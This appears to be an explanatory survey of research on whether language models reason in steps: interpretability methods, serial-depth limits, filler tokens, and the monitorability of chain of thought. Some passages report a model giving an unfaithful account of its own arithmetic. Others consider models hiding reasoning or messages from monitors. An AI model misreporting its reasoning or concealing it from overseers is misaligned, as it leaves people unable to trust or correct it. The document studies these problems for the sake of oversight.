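# Explaining Machine Reasoning That Does Not Proceed in Steps to the People Who Work With It

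## What it means for a machine to reason in steps, and three ways in which it may not

Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, reach their answers by doing arithmetic on long lists of numbers, and only some of this work may appear on the screen as text. People who work with these systems, such as a doctor checking a suggested diagnosis, often want to know how the machine got to its answer, and they expect the explanation to be a series of steps. A step is an intermediate result that someone could state on its own and that later computation uses. In "17 times 6 is 102, and half of that is 51", for example, the 102 is a step. Researchers are far from settling whether the computation inside a language model consists of steps in this sense, and how to explain it honestly where it does not.

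### Adding 36 and 59

Even a two-digit sum shows the difficulty. At school, children learn to add 36 and 59 from the right. They add 6 and 9 to get 15, write down the 5, carry the 1, then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. The order matters because they can't finish the tens column until they know the carry from the ones column.

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that the AI company Anthropic released in October 2024, adds 36 and 59 differently. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces which parts of the model's internal activity lead from "36+59=" to "95", and finds two paths. One works with rough sizes. A part that responds to adding something near 57 feeds a part that responds to adding something near 36 to something near 60, which feeds a part that stands for a sum near 92. The other path uses only the last digits. It combines the 9 and the 6 through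 something like an entry in a memorised addition table, and arrives at a sum that ends in 5.

One path estimates the sum at about 92, and the other finds that its last digit is 5. Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. Neither path uses the other's result, and in this account there is no step for carrying a one.

Lindsey and colleagues also tested whether the table entry functions as they had described. The same entry is active when the model predicts the year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year for volume 36 is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the entry for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" with the one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

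They then asked the model how it had got 95. It wrote that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. That is a correct way to add 36 and 59, but when the researchers traced the model's activity in this longer conversation, they found the same two paths as before. The explanation is plausible but not faithful, since it does not correctly report what caused the output.

Lindsey and colleagues put the mismatch down to training. The model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and it learned to do sums by a separate route, in which the training process adjusted its internal numbers until the right answers came out. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, adds that the written explanations came from people, whereas the model had no such hints about how to calculate "in its head". On this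 account nothing in training tied the explanation to the calculation. (How often models misreport themselves in general is a separate and larger question.)

### What happens in order inside a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or other characters. Some models treat a whole number such as 347 as one token. At each token's position the model holds a list of numbers, often thousands long, called an activation. The activation passes through a stack of layers, and each layer reads it and adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, give the rule for the transformer, the design behind most current language models. Apart from a rescaling step, it is

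h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)

where h(ℓ) is the activation after layer ℓ. The attention term brings in information from other positions. At the equals sign of "36+59=", for example, attention has to fetch what the model needs to know about the 36 and the 59. The MLP term (for "multi-layer perceptron") transforms what is already at the position, using a large collection of simple units called neurons. Because each layer adds to the list and does not replace it, one activation can hold the products of many earlier computations at once.

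After the last layer, a fixed table of numbers called the unembedding matrix converts the activation into a score for every token in the model's vocabulary, and the model picks its next token from those with high scores. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass. The model then adds the new token to its input and runs again. Researchers call any working the model writes out before its answer a chain of thought. This text also becomes part of the input, so it is available to every later pass.

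This design imposes two kinds of order. Layer 20 cannot start until layer 19 has finished, and the tenth token of a reply cannot come before the ninth. Every language model of this type computes in order, so "non-sequential" reasoning has to mean something other than computing without order in time. The design does not determine how the work is arranged within that order. All the neurons in a layer at a given position compute at the same time, so two lines of work can run through the same layers in parallel, as the two paths in the addition do.

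### Unwritten, parallel, distributed

The claim that a model does not reason in steps can mean three quite different things, and people often slide from one to another.

Saying that a model does not reason in steps can mean that it takes steps in order but never writes them down. Someone working out the capital of the state that contains Dallas will probably think of Texas before saying "Austin", but need not mention Texas aloud. If a model does the same, its reasoning is otherwise ordinary, and a good explanation would write out the steps it took.

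It can also mean that the reasoning is parallel, with several computations running at once and then merging. Each may have its own steps, but no single list puts them all in the order they happened. Other models besides Haiku add this way. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, studied open models, whose inner workings anyone can inspect, and found largely separate groups of neurons for the units, the tens and the hundreds. They ran a model on 347+231, which makes 578, and overwrote only the units group with its values from a run on 261+512, which makes 773. The answer became 573, with the first two digits unchanged.

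The swap worked less reliably in Meta's Llama 3, where changing the units group produced the intended answer in 51% of additions in the 8-billion-parameter version and 24% in the 70-billion-parameter version. Baeumel and colleagues also built their main test from sums without carries, where the columns are independent, so parallel work was easier than it would be when adding 36 and 59. Still, the digit groups they found are a second case of a model assembling an answer from pieces it computes side by side. A faithful explanation of such a process would look more like a diagram with converging branches than a list.

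The third meaning is that the reasoning is distributed, so that no part of the computation represents anything on its own. Suppose a machine stored the digit 5 as a pair of numbers whose sum ends in 5, sometimes 8 and 7, sometimes 1 and 4. An observer who saw only the 8 could not tell which digit was stored. If the two numbers are combined only in the final output, there is no intermediate result to report, even though the machine works reliably and every number in it can be inspected.

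This meaning is easy to confuse with the weaker and much better established fact that language models typically use distributed representations, in which each neuron helps code many unrelated things and each thing is spread over many neurons. A single neuron then means little, but a particular combination of neurons may mean something definite. Suppose two neurons code "cat" as (1, 1) and "dog" as (1, −1). The first neuron is 1 in both cases, so it can't distinguish them alone, but the sum of the two neurons is 2 for cat and 0 for dog. Researchers call such readable combinations features, and most current work on the insides of models goes into looking for them. A network can have distributed representations throughout and still compute in steps that people could state once someone has found the right combinations.

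When the model added 36 and 59, its reasoning was unwritten, since it gave the answer without showing any working, and parallel. The example does not show distributed reasoning in the strong sense, because the content of each part that Lindsey and colleagues found can be stated in a short phrase, such as "the sum is near 92", and each path on its own is a short series of steps.

That evidence is limited because the researchers found these parts using a substitute for Haiku's MLP layers, not by reading them directly off Haiku. They trained the substitute out of 30 million features, designed so that only a few are active at a time, because such features are often interpretable. Whatever the substitute failed to reproduce went into "error nodes", which nobody can interpret. The researchers judged that the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases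 they published are successes. Searching for parts that can be stated and reporting where they were found can establish that some of the computation has such parts, but it provides much weaker evidence about the rest.

The choice of parts also depends on who is describing the mechanism. Kantamneni and Tegmark's *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* finds that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix, and proposes that the models add by manipulating these helices with a "Clock" algorithm. This may be a different mechanism, or much the same one divided into different parts.

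Sometimes, too, we can state what a part of the reasoning contains, but it is not what a person would have put there. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B, a small Chinese model, sums of three ten-digit numbers. The model writes its answer from the left, so it needs each carry before it has written any of the columns that produce it. Take the smaller sum 123+392+136. The tens column adds up to 14 and the units column to 11, so the carry into the hundreds column, before rounding down, is 14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51. The actual carry is the whole-number part, 1. Wen and colleagues found that the model's activations were arranged smoothly along this fractional value. They model its mistakes as noise that pushes the estimate across a whole number, which would explain why so many wrong digits are off by exactly one. One can report "a carry of about 0.9" to a colleague,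 but the schoolbook method uses only whole-number carries.

### How researchers look inside

Four methods supply most of the evidence on these matters.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's activations. To find out whether a model represents the last digit of a sum, they might run it on ten thousand sums, save the activation at the equals sign each time, and train the probe to predict the last digit from that activation alone. If the probe succeeds on new sums, the activation contains that information in a form the probe can recover. But a powerful enough probe may work out the answer itself from other traces or from noise. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend simple probes and a control task, in which researchers train the same kind of probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy from the original probe's. If a probe scored 95% on real last digits and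 90% on random ones, little of its accuracy would be due to the network.

A lens translates a model's activations into words. The logit lens does this by applying the unembedding matrix, normally used only at the last layer, to an earlier layer. The result shows which token the model would have produced had it stopped there. Given the sequence A B C A B, a twelve-layer model might rank C among its top twenty candidates at layer 6 but first only at the end. In *Addition in Four Movements*, Yan (2025) combined this lens with probes to follow Llama 3 8B through multi-digit sums. The structure of the formula became readable while the answer was still far down the list of candidates. Deeper in the network, a probe could read the individual digits of the result almost perfectly, and near the output the right token reliably ranked first.

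Early layers may hold information in a format that does not match the final matrix, so some lenses add a correction for each layer. The Jacobian lens, from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce at any later point. In their basic form, all of these lenses return single tokens, so a concept that takes several tokens to spell is hard to detect with them, and one that has no word is even harder.

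In patching, a researcher overwrites part of one run of a model with values from another run and lets the model continue. If the output moves towards that of the other run, the overwritten part influenced it. Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the beginning of a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, which it completes with "Austin". They then replaced the features for Texas with those for California, taken from a matching sentence about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". If the model had only memorised that Dallas goes with Austin, this swap should have made no difference. They also found a shortcut roughly like that memorised link, running alongside the two-step route from Dallas to Texas to Austin, so even this textbook case of silent steps is partly parallel.

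Ablation takes something away and asks which ability suffers. In its simplest form it deletes one direction from an activation. If h is the activation and w the direction, what remains is

h − (h·w / |w|²) w

so that with h = (3, 4) and w = (1, 0) the result is (0, 4): the first component has gone and the second is untouched. Suppose that a model treated in this way still gets the size of its sums right but now gets the last digits wrong. The deleted direction was then probably part of how it handled last digits. If nothing changes, less follows than one might think. Barez and colleagues point out that a second copy of the information, or another pathway, may have taken over, and parallel computation makes this more likely. They add that the sets of components that researchers single out as producing a behaviour typically account for 60 to 80% of its variation, with the rest lying somewhere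 outside.

### Why finding information does not show that the model uses it

Probes and lenses examine a network's activations without changing its computation. They show that an observer can extract information from an activation, but not that later layers use that information, which can be left over from earlier processing.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained an image model until it could count up to ten black squares and rectangles on a grid without mistakes. In the final layers, a probe could predict the total for the whole picture with over 90% accuracy from the activation for the image patch under any one object. Yet when they copied such an activation from a picture with two objects into a run on a picture with one, the model still answered 1, so the total was present in the activation but had no effect on the answer.

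In the middle layers they found the reverse. Probes recovered the total poorly, but copying the activation of the same square, which was present in both pictures, changed the answer from 1 to 2. A probe alone would therefore have pointed to the wrong layers. They tentatively suggest that in the middle layers the model is still gathering information from the objects into a separate position, from which it will read its answer, and that it has finished by the final layers. They tested one small model on artificial pictures, though the pattern held across the 20 pairs they tried.

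Language models show a similar gap. When Qwen3-4B output a wrong digit, Wen and colleagues could train one probe to read that digit and another to read the correct one from the same activation. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) compares the individual features that a probe relies on with those that the model's output is sensitive to. Removing features that belonged to both groups flipped the model's output substantially more than removing an equal number that mattered only to the probe.

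To show that a network carries the one when it adds, researchers must do more than detect the carry with a probe. They must also change the carry inside the network and check whether the next digit changes with it. The same standard applies to anyone who tells a user what a model "was thinking".

### Three views of the process

There are broadly three views of how models reason. The first is that a model has to write out hard reasoning, because a single forward pass can perform only a limited number of operations that build on one another, so the steps are in the chain of thought. The second is that the steps happen inside the network whether or not the model writes them down, and researchers with good enough tools can find them. The third is that there are no steps to find, because the conclusion depends on the whole state of the network at once, and any list of steps is something people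 add afterwards. The disagreement is over what experiments find inside models, how much reasoning now goes unwritten, and whether anyone can put that reasoning truthfully into words. It also raises the practical questions of whether the people who work with these systems need to know the process at all, and whether they can learn from the machine what it has worked out.

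## The view that hard reasoning has to be written out

Most people can multiply 17 by 6 in their heads but need paper to multiply two eight-digit numbers, because they can't remember all the intermediate results at once. On the first of the three views, language models have a similar limit. A model may produce an easy answer in a single forward pass, but for a hard enough problem it has to write intermediate results in its chain of thought, where people can read them.

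*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by about forty researchers, divides the view into two claims. The first is that transformers must use the chain of thought as working memory for sufficiently difficult tasks. The second is that humans can, by default, understand what is in it. The first claim follows from how transformers are built, and the second depends on how companies train them.

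Korbak and colleagues also distinguish between needing to write reasoning out and tending to do so. A model asked for half of 17 times 6 may write "102" before "51" out of habit, even though it could have gone straight to 51. It might drop the habit if training rewarded shorter text or if it learned that someone was reading. A model that needs the text can't stop writing it without failing at the task. They care about this distinction because they want to scan chains of thought for signs of planned misbehaviour, but it matters just as much to a doctor who wants to know how a model reached a diagnosis.

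### The only way back to the first layer

During a forward pass, information moves up through the layers and across from earlier positions to later ones, but never down. Layer 81 can use a result from layer 80, but layer 2 can't. For the early layers to work on that result, the model has to write a token. The token enters at the bottom in the next pass, and every layer can then use it.

The number of layers in a model limits its serial depth, the length of the longest chain of operations in which each needs the result of the one before. If each layer counts as one operation, a 100-layer model that answers immediately can run a chain of at most 100 operations, however long the question is. A longer question adds operations that run in parallel, but it doesn't add layers. If the model first writes 10,000 tokens, the chain can pass through all the layers once per token, which allows up to 100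 × 10,000 = 1,000,000 operations. In general, L layers allow about L dependent operations, and writing T tokens raises this to about L × T.

The model reaches that ceiling only if every token passes on something that the next pass needs. The first layers receive the results of the last layers only through the tokens already written. Choosing one of 150,000 possible tokens conveys at most about 17 bits, whereas an activation holds thousands of numbers.

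### What a fixed number of layers can compute

Complexity theorists study such limits with circuits, which are networks of simple gates. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved that a transformer that answers without first writing out steps can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. Circuits can solve these problems with a depth that stays the same for inputs of every length and a number of gates that grows no faster than some fixed power of that length. The gates can do simple logic and check whether at least a given number of their inputs are on.

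Solving systems of linear equations and checking whether a given grammar can produce a given sentence are both probably outside TC⁰. They are among the hardest problems in P, the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. Most theorists believe that P is larger than TC⁰, which would put both problems outside TC⁰, but nobody has proved it.

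Writing out intermediate results removes the limit on depth. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved that a transformer of fixed depth that writes T tokens can compute anything that a circuit with T gates can, however deep the circuit. In their construction, the model produces each token by looking up one gate's inputs in what it has already written and writing the gate's output. It then has its full depth available again for the next gate.

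The number of tokens a model writes also affects which problems it can solve. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) found that writing tokens adds little, if anything, when their number grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. A number proportional to the input's length is enough to imitate any finite-state machine, which reads its input symbol by symbol and is always in one of a fixed set of states. If the number can grow as any fixed power of the length, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P. The last two results assume a slight modification to the transformer's rescaling step.

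Some limits don't depend on unproved assumptions. Li and colleagues showed that a model with a fixed depth and a fixed number of bits for each number it stores can't compute whether a long enough string of zeros and ones has an even number of ones. Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, studied a chain of table lookups in which each result determines where to look in the next table. The prompt gives the tables in reverse order, so when the model reads a table, it can't yet work out which entry it will need. For L lookups, an L-layer model has to grow very large as the prompt gets longer. Adding one layer avoids this, and so does writing down each lookup, in which case a single layer is enough.

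### A long list of shuffles

Suppose five objects are in the order A B C D E. The first shuffle swaps the front two, giving B A C D E. The second moves the front object to the back, giving A C D E B. Which object is in front after several hundred such shuffles?

The obvious method is to track the order after every shuffle. Theorists like this task because any problem in the class NC¹ can be rewritten as a list of shuffles. NC¹ circuits have gates with two inputs and a depth that grows with the logarithm of the input's length. If NC¹ is larger than TC⁰, which is again widely believed but unproved, no transformer of fixed depth can solve the shuffle task for lists of every length without writing out intermediate steps.

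Li and colleagues trained small transformers on this task. Models that answered immediately were right about 20% of the time in most settings, the same as guessing among five options. Those that wrote out the running order solved it. Li and colleagues also trained models to predict the running order at each position without letting them read their predictions back, and these did not solve the task well either. So the benefit of writing out the order did not come merely from the extra information in the training data.

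The shuffles don't have to be combined one after another, however. A model can combine shuffles 1 and 2 at the same time as 3 and 4, 5 and 6, and 7 and 8. Repeating this reduces eight shuffles to four, then two, then one, so eight shuffles take three rounds and 1,024 take ten. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that transformers can do this with roughly 4 × log₂(n) + 5 layers for n shuffles. By their estimate, 32 layers are enough for 107 shuffles and 80 layers for about 440,000.

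They also trained models on a version of the task. Adding about five layers doubled the length of the list of shuffles that a model could handle with 95% accuracy. Doubling the width of a six-layer model added only about seven shuffles.

A model therefore doesn't necessarily have to write 400 steps to work through a list of 400 shuffles. Evaluating a large logic circuit is a better example of a task that is hard to shorten, because each gate needs the outputs of earlier gates and there is no known way to combine distant stretches of the circuit in advance. Merrill and Sabharwal note that even a model whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input's length can't do this unless P equals NC, the class of problems that many processors working together can solve very quickly. This limit rests on another unproved assumption, that P and NC differ.

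### How deep real models are

Counting a layer as one operation is a simplification, since each layer contains many operations that depend on one another. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) instead counts elementary operations such as additions and multiplications. It defines opaque serial depth as the longest chain of dependent operations between one readable point and the next. Adding eight numbers, for example, has a depth of three, because a circuit can add them in pairs. The paper puts the opaque serial depth of Google's Gemma 3 models at no more than 4,490 for the smallest and 11,662 for the largest.

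Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for a standard transformer:

depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

where L is the number of layers, d the length of an activation and S the number of tokens in the input. For a model with 100 layers, activations of 8,192 numbers and 131,072 tokens, this comes to 100 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 8,600. If the model writes 10,000 tokens, the whole chain can be up to 86 million operations long, but a reader gets a look at it at least every 8,600.

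Sheffield and colleagues found no open model with a depth above 17,000 among those that write out their chain of thought, and depth has grown slowly in recent years. OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the depth of the company's current models, including GPT-6 Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. A latent reasoning model, which passes on activations instead of words, could run through all 86 million operations without producing any text a person could read along the way.

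A model's calculated opaque depth depends heavily on what counts as readable. DiffusionGemma, another Google model, drafts many tokens at once and revises them over repeated passes. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) calculated in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* that its opaque depth is 1.1 times that of the comparable Gemma model if people can read what it passes from one revision to the next, and 28.6 times if they can't.

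All of these figures are upper limits, and nobody knows how to convert them into steps of the size that people use. A step such as "Dallas is in Texas" may take ten elementary operations or a thousand. The theorems show that a limit exists for long enough inputs, but only measurement can show the length at which a particular model will fail. Merrill and Sabharwal noted in 2022 that a transformer may easily solve small instances of a "hard" problem.

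### Writing one thing and computing another

When a problem is too long for one forward pass, a model can reach the answer only by using some of what it writes first. This is the reply to people who doubt longer accounts of reasoning because Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 wrongly described carrying the one. Haiku produced that explanation after the answer, and the sum fits easily into one pass, so the explanation was a rationalisation that had no part in the calculation.

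But this reply applies only to the part of the reasoning that has to be written out. Suppose a model compares two drugs over several pages of dosage calculations. It may need those pages for the calculations, but a preference for one manufacturer could arise within a single pass and never appear in the text. Korbak and colleagues concede that even on hard tasks, the text might contain only harmless-looking reasoning while the rest stays hidden.

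The argument from depth also doesn't show that people can understand the text. A model could in principle give ordinary words private meanings. Korbak and colleagues expect models to use words much as people do because models first learn from human writing. But later training mostly rewards right answers and may weaken this habit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think that fine-tuning could eventually teach a model to hide messages in its text, although they cite tests in which models struggled to evade a monitor on tasks that required a chain of thought. They also point out that a readable token captures only one moment in the model's computation. For example, the text "102, so 51" gives two results but doesn't show how the model got 102.

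### Text as computing time

The words in a chain of thought may not matter, and the model may benefit only from having more positions at which to compute. Researchers test this by replacing the chain of thought with meaningless filler, such as a row of dots. An early test, which Li and colleagues recount, found that dots worked no better than answering directly. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) later showed that on some tasks filler can provide much of the benefit of a real chain of thought.

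Recent models can also use filler. According to *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), 50 counting tokens between the question and the answer raised the accuracy of Kimi K2, a Chinese open model, from 27.3% to 35.6% on a task that involves adding two facts. On a two-step task about the positions of letters, filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 61% to 70%. Filler placed before the question did not help.

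These results count against the idea that text helps only through its meaning, but they fit the argument from serial depth. The dots are the same whatever the model has computed, so they can't carry a result back to the first layer. They add room for parallel work but don't lengthen the longest chain of sequential steps. In their 2025 paper, Merrill and Sabharwal show that a transformer of fixed depth stays within TC⁰ even with many filler tokens. Dots may help a model fetch two facts at once, but they shouldn't help it evaluate a deep circuit.

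The objection does hold for problems of moderate difficulty. On these, a model may write sensible sentences that help it no more than filler dots would, while it does the useful computation in its activations. A reader can't tell from the text that this is happening.

### Three hypotheses and an experiment to separate them

Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, distinguishes three hypotheses. The reasoning may happen mainly in the written text. It may happen mainly in the sequence of internal states, which the text only partly reports. Or neither may be special, and the benefit may come from extra computation in any form.

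Most experiments can't separate these, Wang argues, because asking a model to think aloud changes all three at once. The paper proposes comparing six conditions:

- the model as it is
- the model with a meaningful change to its written reasoning
- the model with equally long text that lacks the relevant meaning
- the model with a targeted change to its internal states
- the model with a sham change to its internal states
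- the model with more computation and nothing else

If the meaningful change to the text alters the answer and text of equal length does not, that is evidence that the reasoning depends on the written text. If the targeted internal change alters the answer and the sham does not, the evidence favours the internal states. If extra computation alone brings most of the gains, the form of the reasoning matters little. Wang would also measure whether the model's answer is fixed before the text reaches it.

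In Wang's own tests on three models, the best method depended on the task. On grade-school mathematics, methods that work on internal states were 1.9 points more accurate than the alternatives with the same amount of computation. Corrupting the text while keeping the internal states also did less damage than corrupting the internal states while keeping the text. On questions that require combining several documents, methods that work on the text led by 2.3 points. On harder mathematics, where the model has to search for a solution, extra computation led by 3.4 points, and on programming there was no clear winner. Wang concludes that researchers should study internal states by default and treat the other cases as exceptions.

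This is weaker evidence against Korbak and colleagues than the paper's title suggests. Grade-school problems may well be short enough for a model to solve without much writing, so the argument from depth does not imply that the text will matter there. The result favouring text is not strong evidence either, because Wang designed the document task so that success depended on the model's written plan. Wang also counts the filler results in favour of extra serial computation, although fixed filler adds only parallel computation. The first two hypotheses can both be partly right, because all the computation between one token and the next happens in activations, even when the model could not continue without the token.

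### What the view predicts

If the view is right, a model that is not allowed to write out its reasoning should do worse as the chain of dependent operations gets longer, on tasks with no known shortcut. Extra layers should postpone the failure much more than extra width, and filler tokens should not prevent it. When the model does write a chain of thought, changing an intermediate result should change the answer on these tasks, but often should not on easy ones.

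If this view is right, reasoning should also be easier to follow when models write more. In *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), OpenAI reports that models that think for longer are generally easier to monitor. It also reports that a small model that reasons at length can nearly match a larger one that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor. Both findings fit the view, but longer reasoning may also be easier to monitor because it gives the monitor more text to read. OpenAI also trained each model in the size comparison only once.

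Finally, as long as depth grows slowly, the longest chains that models can handle without writing should grow slowly too, except for a jump in latent reasoning models. Fast growth at constant depth would not refute the theorems, because training can teach a model to do in one pass what used to take several written steps. It would mean that earlier models had been working far below their limit. Models would then need to write only for longer chains than those earlier failures had suggested, and few of the problems people bring to them might require chains that long.

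## The view that the steps are inside the network and can be found

Many researchers think that a model takes steps in its activations even when its text doesn't show them. This view assumes that a network with billions of connections has separate parts that do separate work. The best-known reason to expect such parts comes from a paper about complex systems in general, published decades before language models.

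### Two watchmakers

Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) compares two watchmakers whose watches have about 1,000 parts each. Tempus builds each watch in one go, and an unfinished watch falls apart whenever he puts it down to answer the phone. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch. When the phone interrupts him, he loses only his work on the unit he is assembling.

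Suppose an interruption comes once in every 100 parts added. Tempus then finishes a watch he has started with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 44 in a million. Hora finishes a unit with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 9 in 10. Hora needs 111 units for each watch, but Simon estimated that Tempus would still take about 4,000 times as long. (Simon's shortcut undercounts Hora's work, and an exact calculation gives about 2,000.)

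Simon applied the same reasoning to problem solving. A safe with ten dials and 100 settings on each has 100¹⁰ combinations, so a blind search takes about 50 billion billion tries on average. If each dial clicks at its correct setting, the average falls to 10 × 50 = 500 tries. A partial result that a solver can recognise as progress works like the click, because the solver can keep it and move on to the next piece.

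Simon concluded that most complex systems will consist of parts within parts, since these are the ones that have time to evolve. Many are nearly decomposable, which means that interactions are strong within each part and weak between parts. Simon's example is a well-insulated building with thick walls between rooms and thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles. Some hours after a disturbance, all the cubicles in a room have about the same temperature, though the rooms may still differ. One thermometer per room is then enough to describe how the whole building behaves. If a neural network is nearly decomposable, a phrase such as "the sum is near 92" could describe a group of neurons in the way that one temperature reading describes a room.

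The argument only partly applies to neural networks. Hora's method helps because interruptions destroy unfinished work, and the safe is easy to open because each dial gives its own signal. Training usually calculates which small change to each connection would reduce the error, then changes all the connections together. This can improve a network whether or not it is divided into separate units. Simon also noted that near-decomposability is a strong property that vanishingly few conceivable systems have. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether trained networks have it.

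### Features and circuits

Mechanistic interpretability is the research programme that looks for these parts. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) describes its aim as recovering simple, understandable algorithms from the structure of a trained network. Researchers look for features, which are readable combinations of neurons, and circuits, which are subsets of the network's neurons and connections that lead from input to output. A circuit for recognising rectangles might have some parts that detect edges, others that detect right angles, and a last one that checks for four right angles. To test a circuit, researchers can run it on its own and count how often its output differs from the full network's.

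Features are hard to find partly because a network may store more of them than it has dimensions. An activation of d numbers has room for only d exactly perpendicular directions, along which each feature can vary without affecting the readings of the others. It has room for many more directions that are nearly perpendicular. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks use these extra directions to store more features, with some interference between features as a result.

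For example, a network can store three features in two numbers, along the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Each feature is read by multiplying the activation by the feature's direction, number by number, adding the products, and ignoring negative results. If only the first feature is on, the activation is (1, 0) and the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so only the first feature registers. If the first two are on, the activation is (0.5, 0.87) and the readings are about 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the correct two register, but more weakly. If all three are on, the activation is (0, 0) and none of them can be read. The scheme therefore works only when few features are on at once.

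If networks do this, single neurons will look like arbitrary mixtures, and researchers need a second model to separate the features. The 30 million features in the study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds came from such a model. These models lose a good deal of information. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, pointed out that inserting one of the best of them at a single layer usually made a language model predict text only about as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power.

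### When a network counts as following an algorithm

Suppose someone thinks that a network adds three numbers by adding the first two and then adding the third to the partial sum. Causal abstraction defines what would make this true. Some part of the network's activations must correspond to the partial sum, and changing that part must change the network's output just as changing the partial sum would change the algorithm's output.

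To test this, a researcher runs the network on 2+3+4, where the partial sum is 5, and on 6+1+5, where it is 7. The researcher then repeats the first run with the suspected part copied in from the second. The algorithm would now compute 7+4, so the network should answer 11. If it answers 9, as it did originally, the part had no effect on the answer. If it answers 12, the part probably holds the total for the whole second sum. An answer of 8 would suggest an algorithm that adds the last two numbers first, because 2+(1+5) is 8.

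Researchers repeat this over many pairs of inputs and report the interchange intervention accuracy:

accuracy = swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's answer / all swaps tried

If 940 of 1,000 swaps give the predicted answer, the accuracy is 94%. This is patching with a precise prediction attached.

The partial sum doesn't have to be stored in separate neurons. Researchers can look for it with distributed alignment search, a method that *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines in detail. They first convert the activation into new coordinates. For the two neurons that together code "cat" or "dog", for example, the new coordinates could be their sum and their difference. The researchers then swap one of the new coordinates and convert the result back. They train the conversion to make the network match the algorithm as closely as possible,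 and then measure the accuracy on inputs not used in training.

### Several algorithms for one network

Passing the test doesn't show that the network follows this algorithm and no other. A network could hold the three numbers in three neurons and add them all at once in the next layer, without ever computing a partial sum. Copying the values of the first two neurons from 6+1+5 into 2+3+4 would still give 6+1+4 = 11, as if the network had added the first two numbers first. Copying the last two would give 2+1+5 = 8, as if it had added the last two first, and both algorithms would score 100% on the test.

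Méloux and colleagues found the same problem in trained networks small enough to check every candidate. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is on when exactly one of two inputs is on. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler operations, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". The researchers tried only two algorithms, and the network matched both perfectly, each in more than one place. They also started from the network, looking for circuits that could compute XOR without the rest of it. They found many that never made a mistake, and each could be interpreted in several consistent ways.

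Two explanations needn't conflict if they answer different questions or describe a system at different levels of detail. Méloux and colleagues excluded such cases by fixing the behaviour to be explained and the method of simplifying it. They suggest that people could stop asking for a unique explanation and accept any that lets them predict or control the network. That would satisfy an engineer who wants to change an output, but not a doctor who wants to know whether the model used the scan or the blood test first, if algorithms that use them in opposite orders both pass. Méloux and colleagues also discuss stricter criteria for people who do want a single explanation, and call for several kinds of evidence to agree.

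It is unclear how much of this ambiguity remains in large networks. They have more places where a wrong algorithm could fit by chance. But an algorithm with many intermediate results yields many more predictions to test, so a wrong one has more chances to fail.

### Any algorithm for any network

Sutter and colleagues raise a more radical objection, which concerns the conversion into new coordinates. If it can be as complicated as one likes, they prove, almost any network matches any algorithm that solves the same task. The proof assumes that:

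- the possible inputs can be listed one by one, as all texts can
- no layer loses any information about the input
- every layer can lead to every possible output, given a suitable activation
- the network has enough neurons, in the right order, to match the algorithm's variables
- the network solves the task

Roughly speaking, an activation that preserves the whole input also contains everything needed to work out the algorithm's answer. A complicated enough conversion can work out that answer itself, then produce an activation that makes the later layers give it. The match is then evidence of how powerful the conversion is, but very little evidence about how the network works.

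The effect also appears in practice. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia, a family of small open language models, on sentences in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, who must be Juana. They proposed an algorithm with one intermediate result, the order in which the names appear. With a flexible, non-linear conversion, this algorithm reached 100% accuracy even in untrained models with random connections. It could also fit the two smallest models, which never learn the task.

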